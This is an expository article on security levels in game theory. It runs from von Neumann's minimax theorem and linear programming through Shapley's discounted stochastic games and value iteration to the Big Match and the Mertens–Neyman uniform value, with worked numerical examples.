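# Security levels in general-sum stochastic games: definition, computation and their role as a floor for cooperation

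## What a player can guarantee: maximin in one-shot games, 1928 to 1950

A player's security level is the highest expected payoff that the player can guarantee whatever the other players do. It matters most when interests are mixed, because the players can then gain or lose together and have something to agree on. A player has no reason to accept a deal that gives less than this level, so it sets a floor under any agreement. In a two-player game, the security level is also the lowest payoff to which one player can hold the other when the other replies as well as possible, and it therefore measures how much a threat is worth.

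In a stochastic game, or Markov game, the players act simultaneously at each step, and their actions and the current state together determine the payoffs and the probability of each next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953. By then the theory of games played only once already had its main results, and the later work relies heavily on them.

### Games, strategies and payoffs

John von Neumann opened the subject in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928) by asking how one of several players should play to get the best possible result when each controls only part of what decides it. His idea of a game was very broad, from roulette to chess, and Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, traces how von Neumann reduced this variety to one simple form. Each player picks a strategy, which is a complete plan for every situation that could arise,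 without knowing what the others have picked. Where chance plays a part, expected values replace actual results.

A finite one-shot game consists of a list of players, a list of strategies for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. A two-player game fits in a table, where one player picks a row and the other picks a column.

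Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over pure (non-random) strategies. Von Neumann pictured a player choosing the proportions of numbers in an urn and then drawing one. An opponent who knows the proportions still can't know the draw.

Von Neumann also required the game to be zero-sum, meaning that the payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. With two players, one player's gain is therefore always the other's loss. General-sum games do not have this restriction.

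### A guarantee of 1, then of 1.5

UCSB's *Game Theory Lecture #9*, a set of course notes from the University of California, Santa Barbara, has an example small enough to solve by hand. These are the row player's payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 0 |
| Bottom | 1 | 2 |

If the row player must pick a single row, Top guarantees only 0 and Bottom guarantees 1, so the best pure guarantee is 1. An opponent who wants to keep the row player's payoff down and must pick a single column can cap it at 3 by choosing Left or at 2 by choosing Right, so the lowest cap is 2. Pure strategies can't close the gap between 1 and 2.

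The row player can guarantee more by mixing than by playing either action alone. If the row player plays Top with probability p, the expected payoff is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p when the opponent plays Left, and 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p when the opponent plays Right. The guarantee is the lower of the two. Since the first rises with p and the second falls, the guarantee is highest where they are equal, at p = 1/4, where both are 1.5. The opponent can also hold the row player to 1.5. If the opponent plays Left with probability q, the row player expects 3q from Top and q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q from Bottom, and both equal 1.5 at q = 1/2.

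So the row player can guarantee 1.5, and a hostile opponent can prevent anything more. The most a player can guarantee is the maximin value, which is the maximum, over the player's own strategies, of the minimum payoff over the opponent's replies. A strategy that achieves it is a maximin strategy. The lowest cap the opponent can impose is the minimax value, which is the minimum, over the opponent's strategies, of the maximum payoff over the player's replies.

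It's easy to see that the guarantee never exceeds the cap. Let the row player use the best guaranteeing strategy and the opponent the best capping strategy. The resulting payoff is at least the guarantee and at most the cap. The hard part is equality, and that is what von Neumann proved in 1928. In every finite two-player zero-sum game with mixed strategies,

maxₛ minₜ u(s, t) = minₜ maxₛ u(s, t),

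where u is one player's expected payoff, s is that player's mixed strategy and t is the opponent's. The common number is the value of the game. This is the minimax theorem.

### Finding the strategy with a linear program

Crossing two lines works for two rows and two columns. Larger tables need a linear program, which is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear expression under linear constraints. Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, sets out the standard construction. Write p₁ and p₂ for the probabilities of Top and Bottom and g for the guaranteed amount. For the example, the program is:

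```
maximise    g
subject to  3p₁ + 1p₂ ≥ g     (the opponent plays Left)
            0p₁ + 2p₂ ≥ g     (the opponent plays Right)
            p₁ + p₂ = 1,  p₁ ≥ 0,  p₂ ≥ 0
```

The solution is p₁ = 1/4, p₂ = 3/4 and g = 1.5. One constraint per column is enough even if the opponent mixes, because a mixed reply gives a weighted average of the payoffs from the pure replies, and an average can't be lower than the smallest of them. A table with m rows and n columns therefore needs only m probabilities, the variable g and n such constraints.

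The opponent also solves a linear program, minimising a cap c subject to 3q₁ ≤ c and q₁ + 2q₂ ≤ c, where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of Left and Right. This is the dual of the row player's program: it uses the same table of numbers with the roles of variables and constraints exchanged. By the strong duality theorem of linear programming, if a program and its dual both have solutions that satisfy their constraints, their best values are equal. Both programs have such solutions here, because any mix satisfies the constraints if g is low enough or c is high enough, so their best values are equal, which is the minimax theorem.

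The two strategies also make the answer easy to check, because the row player's mix of 1/4 and 3/4 guarantees 1.5 and the opponent's even mix prevents the row player from guaranteeing more.

The 1928 paper contained none of this. Von Neumann's original proof showed that a saddle point, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by moving alone, exists for a broader class of functions than expected payoffs. According to Kjeldsen, he first stated the connection with linear inequalities in 1937, in a footnote to a paper about an expanding economy. Ten years later George Dantzig explained his new ideas on linear programming to von Neumann, who responded with a lecture on duality. Von Neumann conjectured that duality and his minimax theorem were equivalent. As von Stengel explains, deriving duality from the minimax theorem is the more awkward direction, and Dantzig's classic proof of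 it has a gap that later authors had to repair. Computing guarantees relies on deriving the minimax theorem from duality, and that derivation is sound.

### The same question in a general-sum game

So far the column player has had no payoffs, only hostility. Here is the same table with a second number in each cell for the column player:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

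The economist John Harsanyi discussed this game in 1964, and Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) return to it in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*. The game is general-sum because the payoffs add up to 5 in one cell and to 2 in two others. The row player's security level is still 1.5. A guarantee has to hold against every reply, including those that would be foolish for the column player, so the column player's motives do not affect the calculation.

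*Minmax and Maxmin*, a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, computes a player's security level by keeping that player's payoffs and replacing the opponent's with the negatives of the player's. The value of the resulting zero-sum game is the player's security level in the original game. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) gives an example in which the opponent's payoffs are the letters a, b, c and d. The player's own payoffs are 100 and slightly less than 1 in the top row, and 2 and 1 in the bottom row. The bottom row guarantees the player 1, whatever values the letters take.

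Each player has a separate auxiliary game. In Harsanyi's example, the column player's security level is 1.6. The column player guarantees this by playing Left with probability 2/5, which yields 1.6 against both Top and Bottom. The row player can limit the column player to 1.6 by playing Top with probability 4/5.

By contrast, the row player's own maximin strategy plays Top only a quarter of the time. Protecting oneself and hurting the opponent are the same thing in a two-player zero-sum game, but they generally require different strategies in a general-sum game, where hurting the opponent can lower one's own payoff. A row player who plays Top with probability 4/5 gets just 0.4 if the column player answers with Right.

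A player's punishment level is the minimax value, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who replies as well as possible. A punishment strategy is one the others can use to hold the player to that level. With two players, von Neumann's theorem applied to the auxiliary game implies that the punishment level equals the security level, whether the players' interests in the original game align or conflict. With three or more players, the two levels can differ.

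### What equilibrium adds

The minimax theorem settles how two players with opposed interests should play. For general-sum games, Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, introduced what is now called a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by switching alone. He proved that every finite game, with any number of players, has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. He also noted that a game's equilibria can differ in their payoffs, unlike in two-player zero-sum games, where all equilibria give each player the same payoff.

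Security levels survive the move to general-sum games as a lower bound on what an equilibrium can pay. The proof takes two lines. Fix a player and an equilibrium:

1. The equilibrium payoff is at least what the player would get by switching to a maximin strategy while the others stay put, because no switch pays in equilibrium.
2. That payoff is at least the security level, because a maximin strategy guarantees the security level against everything.

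Harsanyi's game shows that the bound can be tight. In its only equilibrium, the row player chooses Top with probability 4/5 and the column player chooses Left with probability 1/2. Their expected payoffs are 1.5 and 1.6, exactly their security levels. Each player's equilibrium strategy is also their punishment strategy, so each holds the other to the security level while playing a best response.

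The payoff a maximin strategy guarantees can differ from both the payoff a maximin player actually receives and the equilibrium payoff, though people often confuse the three. Hargreaves Heap and Seven built a symmetric game with three actions per player in which all three payoffs differ. A maximin strategy guarantees 5.5, while the game's only equilibrium gives each player 5.75. Two maximin players who meet get 6.125 each, but a maximin player facing an opponent who tries to punish them gets only 5.5. The equilibrium strategy guarantees no more than 2.5.

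That ordering is specific to the game. In general, a player's expected payoff is at least the security level, both under maximin play and in any equilibrium. Whether maximin is a sensible way to play is a separate dispute.

The second half of that statement covers only equilibria, which are combinations of strategies. A player who picks a strategy from one equilibrium can still get less than their security level if the other player doesn't play the matching strategy. Another game from Hargreaves Heap and Seven has two equilibria, one paying the players 4 and 2 and the other paying them 3 and 5, and each player has a security level of 2. If the players aim at different equilibria, both get 0. If each tosses a coin to choose between their two equilibrium strategies, each averages 1.75, which is still less than the 2 they could have guaranteed.

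### The floor in a picture

Plotting the payoffs in Harsanyi's game shows how security levels relate to agreements. With the row player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the column player's on the vertical, the four cells of the table give the points (3, 1), (0, 2), (1, 4) and (2, 0). Joining them makes a four-sided figure. Every point on its edge or inside it is a feasible payoff pair, which the players can reach by agreeing to toss a coin between cells or, if they play repeatedly, to alternate. The region is therefore convex, meaning that any average of two feasible pairs is also feasible.

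The two players' security levels give the point (1.5, 1.6). Munoz de Cote and Littman call this the disagreement point in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, and argue that no rational player would agree to less than their security level. More generally, a disagreement point is what the players receive if they fail to agree, and using the security levels for it is a modelling choice.

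The vertical and horizontal lines through the point cut off a triangle of feasible pairs above and to the right of it, with corners at (1.5, 1.6), (1.5, 3.25) and (2.6, 1.6). These payoffs are individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least the punishment level. (Some definitions, including the one in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013), require strictly more.) Every other feasible pair gives at least one player less than that player could guarantee alone.

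The triangle is large, and the only equilibrium of the one-shot game is at its worst corner. Suppose the column player always plays Left and the row player tosses a fair coin between Top and Bottom. They then get 2 and 2.5 on average, which is clearly better for both than the equilibrium. But against Left, the row player gets 3 from Top and 1 from Bottom, so he does better by ignoring the coin and playing Top, and nothing in a one-shot game prevents him from doing so. The players can use their security levels to see which agreements are worth having, but they need some further mechanism to enforce one.

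All of this assumes that the table stays the same, but in a stochastic game, choosing Top today may put the players in a different state, with different payoffs, tomorrow. Von Neumann's device of treating a complete plan as a single choice still works in principle, but as Munoz de Cote and Littman point out, the table of plans would have to be infinitely large if the number of steps has no limit. A player also can't solve each day's table separately, because a safe choice today may lead to a much less safe state tomorrow.

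## Security levels in discounted stochastic games: Shapley, 1953

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, showed how to account for future play without listing every plan for an endless game. The player adds to each cell of the current payoff table the amount they can guarantee from the state that follows, then solves the resulting table with von Neumann's theorem. That amount depends in turn on what they can guarantee from the state after that, and so on forever. Shapley proved that exactly one set of numbers, one for each state, is consistent with this calculation in every state, and that these numbers are the player's security levels.

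### The model

Kohlberg and Neyman (2015), in *The Cooperative Solution of Stochastic Games*, define a finite stochastic game by five things:

- a finite set of players
- a finite set of states
- a finite set of actions for each player
- a payoff uᵢ(z, a) to each player i, for every state z and every combination a of the players' actions
- a probability P(z′ | z, a) of moving to each next state z′, for every z and a

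Before each step, all players know the current state and all past actions. They choose their actions simultaneously and receive their payoffs, and then the game moves at random to the next state with the given probabilities.

A strategy specifies, for every sequence of past states and actions, the probabilities with which the player chooses the next action. In a stationary strategy, these probabilities depend only on the current state. With three states and two actions, a stationary strategy consists of three numbers, one for each state, while a general strategy needs infinitely many.

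### Discounting, or a chance that play stops

Because play never ends, the plain sum of a player's payoffs may be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, which is the weight of the next step's payoff relative to this step's. A player who receives u₁, then u₂, then u₃ and so on has a discounted payoff of

u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …

If no payoff exceeds M in absolute value, the total is at most M + δM + δ²M + … = M/(1 − δ).

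δ doesn't have to measure impatience. Suppose instead that every payoff counts in full, but play stops with probability 1 − δ after each step. The player receives the payoff of step t only if play has survived t − 1 chances to stop, which has probability δᵗ⁻¹, so the expected total is the same sum as before. On this reading, 1/(1 − δ) is the expected number of steps: 2 for δ = 1/2 and 100 for δ = 0.99.

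Shapley started from the version with stopping. Hansen, Koucký and colleagues (2012), in *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games*, describe his model as one where the payoff is the plain sum of the rewards and every pair of actions in every state has a positive chance of ending the game. This chance can differ between pairs. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, use a constant rate but note, as Shapley had, that the same methods cover the more general case.

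Attia and Oliu-Barton also multiply the whole sum by 1 − δ, which turns it into a weighted average of the payoffs. This multiplies every level by 1 − δ and leaves the best strategies unchanged. The formulas below use the sum without this factor.

### Shapley's equation

In player i's auxiliary zero-sum game, the opponent tries only to minimize player i's payoff. When the original game is a two-player stochastic game, the auxiliary game keeps its states and transition probabilities, so it is also a stochastic game. Player i's security level in state z, written vᵢ(z), is the value of this auxiliary game when play starts in z. The level depends on the state because a player can guarantee more in some states than in others.

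Suppose for the moment that player i already knows all the levels. In state z, player i chooses action a and the opponent chooses action b. Player i receives uᵢ(z, a, b) today. Tomorrow the state is z′ with probability P(z′ | z, a, b), and from there player i can guarantee vᵢ(z′), which is worth δvᵢ(z′) today. Today's choice is therefore a one-shot zero-sum game whose matrix has the entry

uᵢ(z, a, b) + δ Σ P(z′ | z, a, b) vᵢ(z′)

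in row a and column b, where the sum runs over all next states z′. The level in state z should be the value of this matrix:

vᵢ(z) = val [ uᵢ(z, a, b) + δ Σ P(z′ | z, a, b) vᵢ(z′) ]  for every state z.

This is Shapley's equation. The unknown levels appear on both sides, so a game with ten states gives ten equations in ten unknowns.

So far we have assumed that the security levels exist. To prove this, we need to show that the equation has exactly one solution and that player i can guarantee the amounts in that solution.

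### Why there is exactly one solution

Let T be the operation that takes a list of guesses, one for each state's level, puts them into the matrices in place of the levels, and returns the values of the resulting matrices. A solution to Shapley's equation is a fixed point of T, meaning a list that T leaves unchanged.

The proof uses a lemma of Shapley's about ordinary matrices. If each entry of matrix A differs from the corresponding entry of matrix B by at most d, then the values of A and B differ by at most d. Adding d to every entry of B raises its value by exactly d. Each entry is then at least as large as the corresponding entry of A, so the maximizing player can guarantee at least as much as in A. Therefore val A ≤ val B + d, and swapping A and B gives val B ≤ val A + d.

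Now take any two lists of guesses, w and w*, and let D be the largest gap between them in any state. Today's payoffs are the same in both sets of matrices. Only the part about tomorrow differs, and that part is δ times a weighted average of the guesses, so no entry changes by more than δD. By the lemma, no value changes by more than δD either:

max |Tw(z) − Tw*(z)| ≤ δ · max |w(z) − w*(z)|,

where both maxima run over the states.

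T is a contraction, which means that it shrinks the gap between any two lists to at most δ times its original size, where δ is a fixed factor below 1. T can't have two different fixed points, because it would have to both shrink the gap between them and leave it unchanged. It must have one, because when we apply T repeatedly to a list, each change is at most δ times the previous one, so the lists converge to a limit that T leaves unchanged. Banach's fixed-point theorem generalizes this argument. In Shapley's version with stopping, the factor is 1 − s, where s is the smallest chance of stopping for any pair of actions in any state. Kalogiannis (2021) derives this factor in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, a set of lecture notes on the 1953 paper.

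### Why stationary strategies are enough

Let v be the solution for player i. Whenever the state is z, let player i use a maximin strategy for the matrix of state z. These choices together form a stationary strategy. At every step, whatever the opponent does,

expected payoff today + δ × expected level tomorrow ≥ level today.

The inequality holds even if the opponent remembers the entire history and reacts to it, because a maximin strategy guarantees the security level against every opponent strategy.

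Now suppose that the game stops after t steps and that player i receives a parting payment equal to the level of the state that would have come next. Applying the inequality to the last step, then to the one before it, and so on back to the start shows that the strategy guarantees v(z) in this shortened game. The real game has no parting payment, and it continues after step t. Losing the payment reduces player i's total payoff by at most δᵗ times the largest level, and the later steps can reduce it by at most δᵗM/(1 − δ). Both amounts go to zero as t grows, so the strategy guarantees v(z) in the real game too. This is essentially Shapley's argument as Kalogiannis presents it. Sorin, in *Discounted Stochastic Games*, gets the same result by weighting the inequality for each step by its discount and adding the inequalities, so that the levels cancel and only the payoffs remain.

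The same argument applies to the opponent with the inequality reversed. If the opponent plays an optimal strategy for each state's matrix game, player i can't expect more than v(z), whatever strategy player i uses. Since player i can also guarantee v(z), it is the value of the auxiliary game. Solving a single equation therefore gives a stationary maximin strategy for player i and a stationary punishment strategy for the opponent, and both work from every starting state.

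With a constant δ, the future from a given state looks the same at step 1,000 as at step 1, so neither player needs to remember earlier play. In a game with a fixed number of steps, the future also depends on how many steps are left. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, shows that players can play such a game optimally by looking at the current state and the number of steps left. Renault also shows that players who don't discount at all may have to remember earlier play.

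### An irrational level from rational payoffs

A game with a single live state is enough to show the equation at work. These are the row player's payoffs, with δ = 1/2:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, play continues | 0, play ends |
| Bottom | 0, play ends | 1, play ends |

Once play has ended, the row player gets nothing more, so the level there is 0. The only unknown is the level v in the live state. If the players choose Top and Left, they are back in that state tomorrow, which adds v/2 to the row player's 2. Shapley's matrix is therefore:

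| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 + v/2 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

If the row player plays Top with probability p, the expected payoff is p(2 + v/2) against Left and 1 − p against Right. The two are equal at p = 2/(6 + v), where both come to (4 + v)/(6 + v). Shapley's equation is then

v = (4 + v)/(6 + v), or v² + 5v − 4 = 0,

and so v = (√41 − 5)/2, which is about 0.7016. The quadratic has a second root, about −5.70, but it does not solve Shapley's equation. With v that low, the entry for Top and Left would be negative, the row player would simply play Bottom, and the matrix would have value 0.

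The maximin strategy plays Top with probability about 0.298 each time the players are in the live state. If the opponent always plays Right, this strategy gives the row player 1 − 0.298, or about 0.702. If the opponent always plays Left, the row player's total W satisfies W = 0.298 × (2 + W/2), which again gives about 0.70.

A row player who ignored the future would solve the table with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and play Top a third of the time. That strategy yields 0.8 against an opponent who always plays Left but only 0.667 against one who always plays Right, so it guarantees 0.667 instead of 0.7016. The future only adds to what Top can earn, yet a row player who takes it into account plays Top less often, because the opponent now has more to lose by playing Left and so plays it less.

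The level and the probability of playing Top are both irrational, although every number in the description of this game is rational. This can't happen in a one-shot game with rational payoffs, because its value comes from a linear program and so solves a set of linear equations. Here the equation has a squared term because the probability p multiplies the unknown v and also depends on v.

Other games have irrational levels too, and *Monotone Contractions* (Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues, 2025) traces the observation that this can happen back to Shapley's paper. In one of Renault's examples, which also has a single live state and payoffs of only 0 and 1, the level is 1/(1 + √(1 − δ)) on the averaged scale. This is rational for δ = 3/4, where it equals 2/3, but irrational for δ = 1/2, where it equals 2 − √2. In larger games, the level can be more complicated than a square root. It is always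 a root of some polynomial with rational coefficients, but Hansen and colleagues proved that for N states and m actions per player there are games in which that polynomial needs a degree of mᴺ⁻¹.

### Value iteration

The contraction proof also gives an algorithm. It starts with a value of 0 for every state and applies T repeatedly until the values barely change. Each application requires solving one matrix game per state, which a linear program can do. Because the algorithm starts from 0, the values after n applications are those of the game cut off after n steps.

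This method is value iteration. Loff and Skomra (2026), in *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration*, name Richard Bellman's 1957 method for problems with a single decision-maker as the first algorithm for stochastic games. Shapley had used the same idea in his proof four years earlier.

There are two ways to bound the error. Before starting, one knows that the first guess of 0 is wrong by at most M/(1 − δ) and that each step multiplies the largest error by at most δ, so after n steps it is at most

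δⁿM/(1 − δ).

The size of the last change gives a much better error bound during the calculation. If no number moved by more than c in the last step, later steps can move each number by at most δc + δ²c + … = δc/(1 − δ). This kind of check also works when the discount isn't constant. *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (2026) bounds the error by the difference between successive lists, and *Zero-Sum Semi-Markov Games with State-Action-Dependent Discount Factors* (2021) derives a formula for the number of steps needed for that difference to fall below a chosen threshold.

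For the game with Top and Left, each step replaces v by (4 + v)/(6 + v):

| Step | Estimate | Actual error | Bound from the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.666667 | 0.034895 | 0.666667 |
| 2 | 0.700000 | 0.001562 | 0.033333 |
| 3 | 0.701493 | 0.000070 | 0.001493 |
| 4 | 0.701559 | 0.000003 | 0.000066 |

The error falls by a factor of about 22 at each step, although the theorem guarantees only a factor of 2. The error falls this fast because play continues only if the players choose Top and Left together, which happens about 9% of the time under best play, and δ halves the weight of what follows. In a game where play always continues, convergence can be as slow as the theorem allows.

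How slow that is depends mostly on δ. According to the first bound, the number of steps needed for an error of at most ε is no more than about

ln(M / (ε(1 − δ))) / (1 − δ).

For payoffs between −1 and 1 and an error of at most 0.001, the bound requires these numbers of steps:

| δ | Expected length of play | Steps that are always enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 88 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,146 |
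| 0.999 | 1,000 | 13,809 |

Munoz de Cote and Littman describe the running time as bounded by a polynomial in 1/(1 − δ), 1/ε and the size of the largest payoff. This bound is loose for the number of steps, which grows only logarithmically with 1/ε and the largest payoff. The factor 1/(1 − δ) matters more. Adding another 9 to δ, such as going from 0.99 to 0.999, lengthens the description of the game by one digit but multiplies the work by more than ten. Faster methods exist, but no known algorithm runs in time polynomial in the length of the description on every game, even when only one player moves in each state.

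Players also have to compute strategies from approximate levels. Sorin proved that a player who comes within ε of the best guarantee in each state's matrix loses at most ε/(1 − δ) over the whole game. If the levels are off by ε, the matrix entries are off by up to δε. The player may then overrate one action and underrate another, each by that much, so the loss can reach 2δε at each step and 2δε/(1 − δ) in total. Hansen and colleagues give ε/(1 − δ), which is too low when δ is above 1/2 because it counts the error only once. In the example, a row player who rounds the probability of Top to 0.2985 still guarantees 0.7015, within 0.0001 of the exact level.

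### One auxiliary game for each player

Shapley's paper was about zero-sum games, but its method can be applied to a general-sum game by solving each player's auxiliary game separately. Munoz de Cote and Littman run a zero-sum solver once per player. Each run returns that player's security level, a defensive strategy for that player, and an attack strategy that the opponent can use as punishment.

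With three or more players, the auxiliary game treats all the others as a single opponent who can coordinate their moves and their randomisation. The value of this game is still the player's security level, but opponents who randomise independently may be unable to keep the player's payoff down to that level.

Sorin shows that every finite discounted stochastic game has an equilibrium in stationary strategies, but the contraction argument doesn't carry over to equilibria of general-sum games. A one-shot general-sum game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so no single number can replace the value of the matrix. The proof instead uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which shows that a fixed point exists but not that it is unique or how to reach it by iteration. Security levels avoid these problems and, as in one-shot games, still bound every equilibrium payoff from below.

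The auxiliary game doesn't account for what the punisher loses by punishing. Suppose the column player in the game above receives the same payoffs as the row player. If they choose Top and Left at every step, each gets 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4. But the row player's auxiliary game hasn't changed, so the row player's security level is still 0.7016, and by symmetry so is the column player's. The column player can hold the row player to 0.7016 by playing Left with probability 0.298 at every step. Since their payoffs are identical, the column player then also gets at most 0.7016, about 3.3 less than if both had played Top and Left.

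## Guarantees for players who do not discount, 1957 to 1981

Shapley's equation has a unique solution because δ is below 1. A player who cares only about the long-run average does not discount. On the averaged scale, where today's payoff has weight 1 − δ, setting δ = 1 removes the payoffs from the equation, so assigning any one number to every state solves it. Gillette introduced these undiscounted games in 1957, but the proof that players in them have security levels came only in 1981.

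### One strategy for every small discount rate

The discount rate is r = 1 − δ, so a very patient player has an r close to 0. All payoffs in this section are on the averaged scale.

"Not discounting" can mean several things. The player may have a tiny discount rate r of unknown size, or may face a long game of unknown length. Play may also go on forever, in which case the player looks at the average payoff over the first n steps as n grows. That average may never settle down, so a cautious player uses its limit inferior, roughly the lowest level to which it keeps returning. Kohlberg and Neyman argue that, for any ε > 0, a single strategy should secure the guaranteed amount, to within ε, in all of these cases.

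A single decision-maker can always do this, because David Blackwell proved in 1962 that one pure stationary strategy is optimal for every sufficiently small r. As Renault explains, each pure stationary strategy yields a payoff that is a ratio of two polynomials in r. There are finitely many such strategies, and two different ratios are equal at only finitely many values of r, so one strategy remains optimal for all r below some threshold. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) credits work from 1969 with the same result for two-player games with perfect information, where the players do not move simultaneously. Difficulties arise when they do.

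### The Big Match

Gillette's example, the Big Match, has one live state. At each step the row player either continues or stops the game for good, while the opponent chooses Left or Right. These are the row player's payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 1 |
| Stop | 1, now and forever | 0, now and forever |

The row player would like to stop on a Left, but has to decide before seeing the opponent's choice.

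The discounted game is easy to solve. Suppose the live state is worth 1/2. Continuing yields (1 − r)/2 against Left and r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2 against Right, while stopping yields 1 against Left and 0 against Right. A row player who stops with probability r/(1 + r) therefore expects exactly 1/2 against either column, and an opponent who picks a column by tossing a fair coin holds the row player to 1/2. So 1/2 solves Shapley's equation for every r. The value is also 1/2 when the game has a known number of steps, and the row player should then stop with probability 1/(n + 1) when n steps are left.

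The row player's best strategy depends on the discount rate r, even though the value does not. Suppose the row player uses the strategy that is best for a rate s, while the true rate is r. An opponent who always plays Right holds the row player to r/(r + s), and one who always plays Left holds the row player to s/(r + s). The guarantee is the smaller of the two. With s = 0.01 and r = 0.0001, it is just under 0.01, whereas the strategy that is best for r guarantees 0.5. Kohlberg and Neyman make the same point by using the strategy that is best for r when the true rate is r². It then guarantees almost nothing if r is small.

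For the long-run average, every stationary strategy guarantees the row player only 0. If the row player stops with positive probability at each step, the opponent can always play Right, and the row player will eventually stop and receive 0 forever. If the row player never stops, the opponent can always play Left, and the row player receives 0 at every step.

Letting the stopping probability depend on the stage number doesn't help either. The opponent can play Right until the chance that the row player will stop at any later stage is below ε, and then switch to Left permanently. Except with probability below ε, the row player either has already stopped at 0 or will receive 0 at every stage after the switch.

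### Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy

Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a way out in 1968 by making the stopping probability depend on what the opponent has done. In the version Renault presents, the row player in effect keeps a balance k. It starts at a whole number K, goes up by 1 whenever the opponent plays Right and goes down by 1 whenever the opponent plays Left. At each step the row player stops with probability

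1/(k + 1)².

An opponent who often plays Left keeps the row player's payoffs low, but also lowers the balance. This makes the row player more likely to stop on a Left, which gives a payoff of 1 forever. The row player is certain to stop at a balance of 0, so against endless Lefts it stops within K + 1 steps. Against endless Rights, the stopping probability shrinks so quickly that the chance of ever stopping is only 1/(K + 1). An opponent who plays Right for a long time and then switches to Left gains nothing in the long run, because the Lefts bring the balance back down to 0.

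These are simple opponents, and the guarantee has to hold against all of them. Renault's proof counts the live state as worth 1/2 and shows that a row player with balance k can then guarantee k/(2(k + 1)). If the opponent plays Left, the row player either stops and gets 1 or goes on with balance k − 1. If the opponent plays Right, the row player either stops and gets 0 or goes on with balance k + 1. For k of at least 1, the expected guarantee after the step is:

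```
Left:   1/(k+1)² + (1 − 1/(k+1)²) · (k−1)/(2k)      = k/(2(k+1))
Right:              (1 − 1/(k+1)²) · (k+1)/(2(k+2))  = k/(2(k+1))
```

Both equal the guarantee before the step, so no sequence of Lefts and Rights can wear it down.

The live state actually pays 0 or 1 at each step, though, and not 1/2. Here the balance helps again. It can't go below 0 while play continues, so the Lefts never outnumber the Rights by more than K, and the row player's total never falls more than K/2 behind a steady 1/2 per step. Over n steps, the expected average payoff is therefore at least

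K/(2(K + 1)) − K/(2n).

The same strategy works for all small discount rates. Kohlberg and Neyman show that any set of weights that never gives a later step more weight than an earlier one is a mixture of plain averages over the first n steps, for various n. Applied to discounting, this turns the bound into K/(2(K + 1)) − Kr/2. With K = 49, the strategy compares as follows with the stationary strategy that is best at r = 0.01:

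| Discount rate r | Guarantee of the stationary strategy | Guarantee of Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.500 | at least 0.245 |
| 0.001 | 0.091 | at least 0.465 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | at least 0.487 |
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | at least 0.489 |

A larger K brings the guarantee closer to 1/2 but takes longer to do so. No strategy guarantees exactly 1/2 in the long run. If a strategy stops with positive probability after some string of opponent moves, the opponent can choose moves by tossing a fair coin until that string comes up, play Right once, and then go back to tossing the coin, which pushes the row player's expected average below 1/2. If the strategy never stops, the opponent plays Left forever. The row player's security level is still 1/2 because the player can guarantee an average arbitrarily close to it.

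### The level as discounting vanishes

In most games, unlike in the Big Match, the discounted level changes with r. Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that it nevertheless settles down as r goes to 0. For r close enough to 0, the level in each state z is a convergent series in a fractional power of r:

vᵣ(z) = c₀(z) + c₁(z) r^(1/q) + c₂(z) r^(2/q) + …

where q is a positive whole number that depends on the game.

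The proof expresses the optimality of the strategies and the correctness of the levels as a finite list of polynomial equations and inequalities in r, the levels and the action probabilities. The Tarski–Seidenberg theorem then makes it possible to eliminate the probabilities, leaving polynomial conditions on r and the levels alone. Curves defined by polynomial conditions have such series near 0.

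In Renault's example from the previous section, the level is 1/(1 + √r) = 1 − √r + r − …, so q = 2. The square root makes convergence slow. At r = 0.0001, when the expected length of play is 10,000 steps, the level is still about 0.01 below its limit of 1.

The series also rules out levels that oscillate forever as r shrinks, so their total movement is finite. Renault uses this to show that the value of the n-step game converges to the same limit c₀(z), by comparing it with the discounted value at r = 1/n. The n-step values may have no such series, since Bewley and Kohlberg found a game in which they behave like (ln n)/n.

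All this tells a player what is achievable at each known small r. It doesn't provide one strategy for all of them.

### The Mertens and Neyman theorem

Kohlberg extended Blackwell and Ferguson's result in 1974 to all games with a single live state. Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman then proved it for every two-player zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions. Their full proof appeared in 1981, and Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, gave a two-page account. Let v(z) be the limit of the discounted values. For every ε > 0 there are a strategy for the row player and a number N such that, from every starting state z and against every strategy of the opponent,

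- the expected average payoff over the first n steps is at least v(z) − ε for every n > N, and
- the expected limit inferior of these averages is at least v(z) − ε.

The opponent likewise has a strategy that holds the row player to at most v(z) + ε in every sufficiently long game, and in the limit superior when play never ends. By the argument about mixtures of averages, both guarantees also hold for every sufficiently small r. We call v(z) the uniform value of the game.

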